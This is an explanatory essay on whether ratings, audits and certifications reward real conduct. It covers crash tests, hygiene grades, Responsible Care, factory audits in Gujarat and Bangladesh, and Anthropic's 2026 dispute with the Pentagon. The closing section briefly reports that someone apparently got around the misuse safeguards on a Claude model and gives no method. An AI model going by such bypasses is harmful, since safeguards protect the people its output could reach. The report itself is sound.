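Meier, Servaes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Care About ESG?*, used a measure a little closer to companies' conduct. They matched barcode records from 24,224 American stores between 2008 and 2019 with environmental and social ratings of 196 companies. When a company's rating rose by a typical amount for that company, its sales were about 6% higher the following year. The comparison was tight because it followed the same company's products in the same county over time and allowed for trends in each product category. The gain came from selling more units, and the researchers found no clear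 change in prices.

Ratings still measure conduct only indirectly, and Bams and van der Kroft found that some raters reward promises more than results. Meier and colleagues' findings were similar when they replaced the ratings with a count of bad incidents reported in the press. Companies would find it harder to improve that count by making promises, but it leaves out anything journalists missed.

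Shoppers also seem to learn about a company's merits from its advertising but depend on journalists to learn about its faults. Sales responded to the strengths listed in a company's rating, especially if the company advertised heavily, but showed no detectable response to the listed concerns. A falling rating hurt sales more when press coverage of the company's failings increased.

Researchers disagree about how often bad news reduces a company's sales. Meier and colleagues found that sales fell after environmental and social scandals but not before them. *How does ESG shape consumption?* compared products bought by the same household and put the drop at 5–10%. But an earlier study by Christensen and colleagues, which used much of the same data, found that most revelations of social misconduct made no difference to sales. The exceptions were severe events with unusually heavy press coverage,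 about 3% of the total. Meier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the companies studied. Theirs were mostly large and listed in the United States, while the average company in the earlier study was small, private and foreign, and shoppers may not have known which products it made. If so, exposure mainly threatens well-known companies.

### How crash tests work, and who pays

Car buyers have a more direct measure of performance in the crash ratings that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has published since 1997. Laboratories crash new cars carrying dummies into barriers and poles, and sensors in the dummies record the forces on them. Other tests measure how badly the front of the car would injure a pedestrian and check whether features such as automatic braking work. Each car can earn up to five stars, and according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV,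 a car that merely meets the legal requirements gets none.

Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support Euro NCAP, but carmakers pay for many of the tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car covers the cost. Each member organisation sponsors at least one car a year, and manufacturers often sponsor their own. The sponsor normally also chooses the laboratory. This gives laboratories a reason to please carmakers, and several rules limit the danger:

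- Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars, which may mean buying them anonymously from a dealer or picking them at random from production.
- No make of car may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row.
- If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP withholds the rating until it has tested the model again. It also picks the manufacturer's next two models by a stricter method, such as from dealers' stock.
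- Safety equipment that customers must pay extra for does not count towards the basic rating.

In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Insurers have a reason to want accurate ratings, since they pay for many crash injuries.

### What the ratings changed

Carmakers were hostile to Euro NCAP at first. In February 1997, critics insisted that no car could ever earn four stars, then the maximum, according to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history written by people from Euro NCAP and its member bodies. A Volvo earned four that July. In 2001 a Renault became the first car with five, and manufacturers increasingly made five stars the goal for every new model. They strengthened passenger compartments, fitted side airbags and removed hard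 objects from around the driver's knees.

There is less direct evidence that the star ratings increased car sales. The history by van Ratingen and colleagues has no sales figures, and the evidence comes mainly from what manufacturers did. They paid for tests of their own cars and redesigned them to score better, which would make little sense if they thought buyers ignored the results. They may also have feared bad press or stricter laws.

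Better-rated cars do seem to protect people better on the road. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite research by the Swedish road authority and Monash University, which found cars with three or four stars about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good in one American test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustments for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving. For cars rated acceptable the figure was 11%, so the last step up to a good rating made little measurable difference. The study covered all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify the kind that the test imitates, for which the benefit is probably larger. But cars with good ratings tended to be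 newer designs, so some of the 12% may come from other improvements.

*Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, however, found no link between IIHS side-crash ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat, though only 172 of the passengers studied were in rated cars.

The law deserves some of the credit too. The European Union made front and side crash tests compulsory for new cars from October 1998, despite strong industry opposition. Ward (2018), in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits these standards with halving deaths among car occupants in Europe. Ward was then head of Global NCAP, which promotes ratings, so he had no obvious reason to favour regulation over ratings. The standards and the ratings began within two years of each other, so the overall fall in deaths cannot show how much each contributed.

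### The side that nobody tested

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in the main IIHS frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the crashes that killed or badly hurt them involved only the front corner. IIHS therefore introduced the small overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The barrier misses the structure that absorbs the energy of most frontal crashes, so the wheel and door pillar can be pushed back towards the driver.

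About 10% of cars did well in the crash tests at first, and 40% were rated poor. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

In 2016 IIHS engineers repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

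| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. The Rogue's door pillar tore off. Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that these two cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only where the test would strike. These two cars looked symmetrical, so even an expert who inspected them could have missed the difference.

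IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. The manufacturers had therefore not cheated, and protection for drivers did improve. But several had left front passengers with weaker protection than drivers in cars that carried the best available rating. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

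The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when IIHS engineers ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers who sold there had reason to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides for it.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* (2017). Five of seven small SUVs earned one in a later round. By 2023 virtually every car IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

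In terms of the honesty condition, the chance of detection was close to 1 for a weak driver's side and close to 0 for a weak passenger's side, so several manufacturers invested more in the driver's side. Euro NCAP had the same problem with knee injuries. Its dummies always sat in the same position, so their knees hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers removed the hazards from those areas but often left hard structures nearby, where real people's knees could hit them. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole dashboard and deducting points for hazards anywhere on it.

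Crash tests may still have other gaps. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, estimate that young women are about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in comparable crashes. They suggest this may be partly because testers have mostly used dummies modelled on an average man.

### Restaurant grades and the missing 20%

Hygiene grades resemble crash ratings in that public inspectors award them, diners can read them at a glance, and the diner is the one who would fall ill. Los Angeles introduced them in 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and the result became a standard argument for giving consumers simple information.

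Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested the result with more data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading began. Illness then dropped sharply in 1998 across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When they analysed those counties as though they had introduced grades, they found the same apparent benefit. A handful of outbreaks also accounted for most of the hospital admissions, so researchers comparing only a few years could easily mistake a chance drop in illness for an effect of grading.

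Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply published with the critique. Admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California, but Jin and Leslie acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Those neighbouring counties are the better comparison because the same outbreak had affected them. The grades may still have prevented some illness, since, as Ho and colleagues point out, designs that properly limit false positives are too imprecise to detect even a substantial effect.

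Diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed them in San Francisco, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The link between the scores and the risk of illness is weaker. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A restaurant can therefore keep or lose customers because of its grade, whether or not its food makes anyone ill.

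### Buyers and pedestrians

Four features of crash tests helped tie carmakers' rewards to how well their cars performed. The tests measured physical damage closely related to injury, bodies outside the industry ran them, buyers themselves benefited from safer cars, and the testers made the tests harder once most cars passed. Independent inspectors gave out hygiene grades, and buyers had a stake in the results, but there was no reliable measure of whether the grades prevented illness. The fair trade label had an independent certifier but didn't protect the buyer, and many shoppers stopped choosing the labeled product when it cost a dollar more.

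Euro NCAP's records offer a cleaner way to judge how much the buyer's interest matters. From the beginning, Euro NCAP tested how well cars protected both occupants and pedestrians, and gave separate stars for each. Both ratings involved the same manufacturers, the same testing body and most of the same incentives, but pedestrians don't choose the car.

A decade after Euro NCAP's launch, 97% of the 34 models it tested in one year earned four or five stars for protecting adult occupants. None earned four for protecting pedestrians, and about two-thirds earned only two. In a statement published in The Auto Channel's *New Rating System To Address Low Pedestrian Scores* (2008), Euro NCAP was concerned that many manufacturers pursued high occupant scores to attract consumers while neglecting other areas. The Citroën C6 had earned four pedestrian stars in 2005 with a bonnet that popped up to cushion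 the impact, but few manufacturers copied it.

In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced the separate ratings with a single one. To get five stars, a car now needed a minimum score for pedestrian protection, which was 25% in 2009 and 40% from 2010, according to Euro NCAP's review of 2009 (2010). The Audi A4 scored 39%, which was enough in 2009 but would have fallen just short in 2010. Buyers who wanted five stars to protect their families now also paid for a bonnet that was safer for pedestrians, and manufacturers had to supply one to attract those buyers.

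Pedestrian scores then rose markedly. Manufacturers fitted softer bumpers and pop-up bonnets, and moved stiff parts away from where a pedestrian would hit them. The European Union adopted a regulation on pedestrian protection in the same year, so the new rating was not the only cause. Van Ratingen and colleagues also mention that Euro NCAP had made its pedestrian targets easier to reach, which may explain some of the rise.

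The scores appear to track real injuries. In German accident records from 2009 to 2011, 0.58% of pedestrians hit by a car with a pedestrian score of 5 points died, and 27.4% were seriously injured. For cars with 22 points, the figures were 0.37% and 22.9%.

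## Chemical plants and garment factories: codes, audits and who hires the auditor

Toxic waste from a chemical plant reaches its neighbours, and a fire in a garment factory kills the people who sew there. Neither group buys the product, so like pedestrians they depend on others to make the company careful. Some industries have let companies check themselves, while others rely on auditors the factory hires or inspectors it cannot choose. Because pollution can be measured, researchers have tested some of these arrangements against what the factories actually did.

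### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company suffered for others' carelessness and could do little about it alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

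The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but by no set amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

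This put both the chance of exposure (p) and the penalty (F) close to zero in the honesty condition, p(R + F) ≥ C. Some scholars still expected the code to work, because chief executives might be ashamed to let their peers see them lag behind, and the association's thousands of meetings a year could spread better techniques and stricter norms.

King and Lenox tested these expectations on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type, and a company counted as improving if its plants' scores fell from one year to the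 next.

Companies that were dirtier than similar companies were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during those years, so this stricter test relied on little data. The results give no sign that the code sped up improvement, and they give weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

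The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the code may not have been the reason. After 1990, the pace of improvement picked up among non-members and hardly changed among members. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have shifted their attention to non-members. They compare membership to a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike, which is the condition for a market for lemons.

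Georgia-Pacific, one of the participating companies, considered the programme effective despite this assessment, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox acknowledged that members might look dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identified further problems with King and Lenox's study. Companies might have joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted to learn from others, which would make the code look less effective than it was, or to get credit for cuts they were going to make anyway, which would make it look more effective. King and Lenox had also estimated changes in plant size partly from production figures that companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or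 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used pressures on a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from companies' reasons for joining. Suppose local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but nothing has directly changed at its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then differs from that of similar plants outside the scheme, membership is the likely reason. The method fails if the New Jersey plant's new techniques spread to Louisiana, so the researchers ran statistical checks for this sort of problem.

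They found that, on average, membership did not reduce pollution for a given number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. In a larger set of 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

The code may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions do it little harm. If so, companies had a reason to follow the safety practices even though nobody checked.

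### Certification without a pollution target

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Auditors visited headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

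*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change to outside certification, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

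According to Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft, the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. This may explain the result, because certification raised the chance of catching a member with no management system, while a member with a good system and high emissions could still pass. The draft also mentions more encouraging evidence on ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certificate. The two most systematic studies found that factories certified to that standard cut pollution more than others did. This suggests that certifying a management system can help, though ISO 14001 is voluntary, and the companies that choose it may be keener to improve.

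King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident. One detailed study judged the nuclear program highly successful. The nuclear operators' association inspected its own members, and a government regulator could act on its findings. Twice the association gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Closure was a heavier penalty than the chemical association could impose, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, which made cooperation easier.

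### A certificate three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. On 20 August the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and wages.

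Several organisations were involved in certifying the factory. Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit, ran the standard, and a related agency oversaw the companies that issued certificates. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) names the Italian company RINA as the issuer in this case. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, RINA had left the audit to a subcontractor in Pakistan. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors visited the factory in August and that Social Accountability International got much of its own funding from corporations.

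A factory that wants this certificate hires the certifier, so a strict certifier risks losing customers to a lenient one. But the Karachi factory had also passed inspections for a buyer. In a reply published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, the buyer said an independent auditor had examined the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings remained. So changing who pays would not have been enough on its own. A buyer that wants cheap clothes on time may also prefer an auditor who finds nothing wrong.

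The owners and the main buyer, the German retailer KiK, also used the certificate to defend themselves after the fire. The owners' lawyer argued that it proved they had run a model business, as Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*. KiK cited it as evidence that it had placed its orders in good faith. King and Lenox had warned that a company could use membership of Responsible Care in the same way, to show after an accident that it had not been negligent. A weak audit may therefore lower F as well as leave p near zero. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fight for justice continues eight years on from garment factory fire* includes the argument that the certificate left neither the owners nor KiK with any incentive to make the building safer.

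Italian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after the victims' association submitted a report on RINA in 2014. Legal penalties are a weak threat to a careless auditor because such cases take a long time and the certifier is far from the factory.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

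The result on payment is consistent with a conflict of interest, but suppliers that pay for their own audits may also treat workers differently from other suppliers. The results from repeat visits are also ambiguous, because a factory may have fixed the problems the auditor found the first time. To tell a lenient auditor from a good factory, researchers need a second measurement of the same factory at about the same time.

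### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provided that second measurement. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, because the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and could close a polluting plant or cut off its water and electricity.

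Auditors often appeared not to be doing the work, because they charged less than a proper audit cost. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants claimed that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

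The researchers worked with the board on a new system and tested it on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
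- **Payment from a common pool.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees a plant. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

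Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Soot and dust from boilers gave the clearest picture. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show that a plant complied without looking suspiciously good:

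| Audit system | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Engineers' readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but the table shows that auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

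Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research centre J-PAL, reports the fall as 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. Part of the average effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

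The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts and many remained above the limit. This fits the way the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. The new audits raised p for every plant but didn't change F. Plants with a large F cleaned up, while plants that expected only a warning letter mostly did not.

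### Which part did the work

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks each contributed, because they began together at the same plants and the sample was too small to test them separately. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year.

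Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks an auditor's work, the auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient will get more work, whatever the repeat checks find. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is below the cost of measurement, they can't afford to do honest work.

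The fee and the bonus could have achieved little alone. The researchers estimated that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them (C in the auditor's honesty condition). The fixed fee was only 21,000 higher than the usual price, and dishonest auditors received it too. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 more than the least accurate. On these averages, an auditor would have made more money by inventing the readings, even if doing so was certain to put them in the lowest pay group. Auditors who did the work must have had another reason, such as fear of losing their licence or future assignments, and the repeat checks made that fear more realistic.

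By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300. Duflo and colleagues warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also observed the system for only two years, and the engineers who did the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the design in 2015. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy, reports that the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. Its list does not include paying auditors for accuracy. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the board's staff nor the plants can influence the choice.

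India's government issued national environmental audit rules in August 2025. They provide for random assignment of auditors and bar those with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors should also be paid from a common pool rather than directly by the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment never tried random assignment without such a pool, so its results cannot show how much this omission matters.

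### The Bangladesh Accord

The Gujarat design relied on a government that could shut plants down. Clothing companies and trade unions created a private substitute in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two of the factories inside had undergone social audits, but these did not cover the building's structure.

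The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed the following month, was a contract between clothing brands and unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. The brands funded it through annual fees of up to $500,000 each, based on how much they bought from Bangladesh. Engineers working for the Accord, whom the factories neither chose nor paid, inspected buildings for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord published their reports and a repair schedule for each factory, so workers, journalists and rival buyers could see which repairs were late.

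A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the Accord at once. This made F very large for a factory that depended on exports, and regular inspections brought p close to 1 for the hazards on the engineers' list. A factory risks much less in an ordinary audit, because a buyer who leaves is only one customer and others may never hear why.

The contract also bound the brands. They had to offer commercial terms that made repairs affordable, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its commitments. Unions brought two such cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at the brand's suppliers. A brand that signed and then did nothing therefore risked a bill as well as bad publicity, unlike a member of Responsible Care.

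By autumn 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems. By 2020, according to the Accord's own records, factories had fixed about 90% of the problems found in the first inspections. Dozens of factories had by then lost their buyers for failing to make progress. Completed repairs are a closer measure of safety performance than a management system is, but these figures do not show how many deaths the repairs prevented. Factories were not assigned to the Accord at random, and a government programme and a rival scheme led by North American retailers were inspecting other factories in the same years, so there was no untouched group for comparison.

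Many repairs ran years behind schedule. Factory owners paid most of the cost of fire doors, sprinklers and stronger columns, and complained that brands demanded safer buildings without paying more for clothes. Manufacturers and government officials also objected to a foreign-run body that could in effect close a Bangladeshi business. Labour advocates generally supported the Accord but pointed out that it did little about low wages and left out many subcontractors.

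The engineers' inspections did not at first cover boilers, a gap like the one IIHS found on the passenger's side of cars. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed more than ten people. The Accord added boilers to the inspections afterwards.

In 2020 the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which manufacturers share control with brands and unions. This gave the factories a say in the inspections for the first time. The brands' binding commitments continued from 2021 under a new agreement, the International Accord.

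## Claude's business customers: a refused contract and an unwelcome safeguard

The clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord used their buying power to protect workers in other companies' factories. Businesses that pay for AI models could do the same for people the models might harm. Two events in 2026 tested whether they do. Both involved Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has built much of its reputation on safety. In the first, Anthropic refused the American military's terms, and its share of business customers kept growing. In the second, it began keeping records of how businesses used its most capable public model to catch misuse, and several large companies restricted its use.

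### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The department refused and in March 2026 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with both the government and military contractors.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming in its complaint that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term, according to Fortune (2026). The possible losses went well beyond military work. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing in which the chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that,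 at a hearing the day after the company sued, a lawyer for Anthropic said more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about continuing. A financial services company had also paused negotiations. Anthropic had an interest in making the damage look large, because it was asking the court to act quickly.

By 1 May, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. Anthropic's refusal was costly, which makes it a stronger signal than a policy document. But it may have done little to reduce the harm Anthropic feared, since the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

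### What the payments show

Ramp, which handles corporate card and invoice payments, estimates each month what share of American businesses pay each AI developer. Its *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, the month of the designation. This was Anthropic's largest monthly gain on record, and Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's threat.

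Customers may have rewarded Anthropic for its stand, but its share was already climbing fast. It had been 14.3% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The table combines the March figure with those in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*:

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Gain in percentage points |
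|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 2.8 |
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 |

The share grew by about a quarter in February and again in March. If March had only repeated February's gain in percentage points, the share would have reached 29.3%. The actual share was 1.3 points higher, and the dispute and anything else that changed that month could explain that difference.

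Coding products explain much of the earlier growth. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software, and by February it could not meet demand for its products. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion in April, and points to the success of coding agents. Later data fit this account. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

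Kharazian doubted that performance fully explained Anthropic's gain, because OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was about as good and cost less. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly through the backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, which also influenced some consumers. But if businesses had switched in protest, OpenAI's share should have fallen in March, and it hardly changed. Anthropic trailed OpenAI by about 11 points in February and 4.6 in March, and the gap narrowed almost entirely because Anthropic's share grew.

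In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and each company lost about 4% of its business customers a month. A manager who admired Anthropic's stand might have added Claude without cancelling ChatGPT.

The steady growth could also hide opposite effects, if the designation drove some customers away while the stand attracted others. Ramp's figures are poorly suited to detecting this. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any that paid for AI during the month. It can miss purchases made outside Ramp, and it doesn't show whether anybody used the product. Ramp's customers also seem unusually keen on AI. In September 55.9% of them paid for it, whereas a representative government survey in the spring found that 19.8% of American businesses had used it in the previous two weeks.

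The index counts a small subscription the same as a contract worth millions, although Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. OpenAI raised a similar objection in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, where a spokesperson described its large deals as "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp does count invoices, but its data probably include few of the big military contractors that had the most to fear from the designation.

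Ramp also revises its figures. The share of businesses paying Anthropic was 41% in May, and 董's *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？*, a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report, describes this as a rise of 2.5 points. Ramp must therefore have revised its April figure from 34.4% to about 38.5%. That four-point revision is larger than any change in the March figures that might need the Pentagon dispute to explain it. The data are good evidence that the dispute did not stop Anthropic from winning business customers, but not that it helped.

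### Danger as advertising

In June Kharazian suggested another way conflict with the government could help sales. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, apparently because somebody had found a way around the safeguards. To comply, the company withdrew both models from all customers.

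Kharazian expected the order to increase sales if it had any effect. He told TechCrunch that "there's a lot of aura" in having a model labeled too dangerous to use (*Anthropic's latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it*, 2026). He also pointed out that the month of the supply-chain designation had been Anthropic's best for business adoption.

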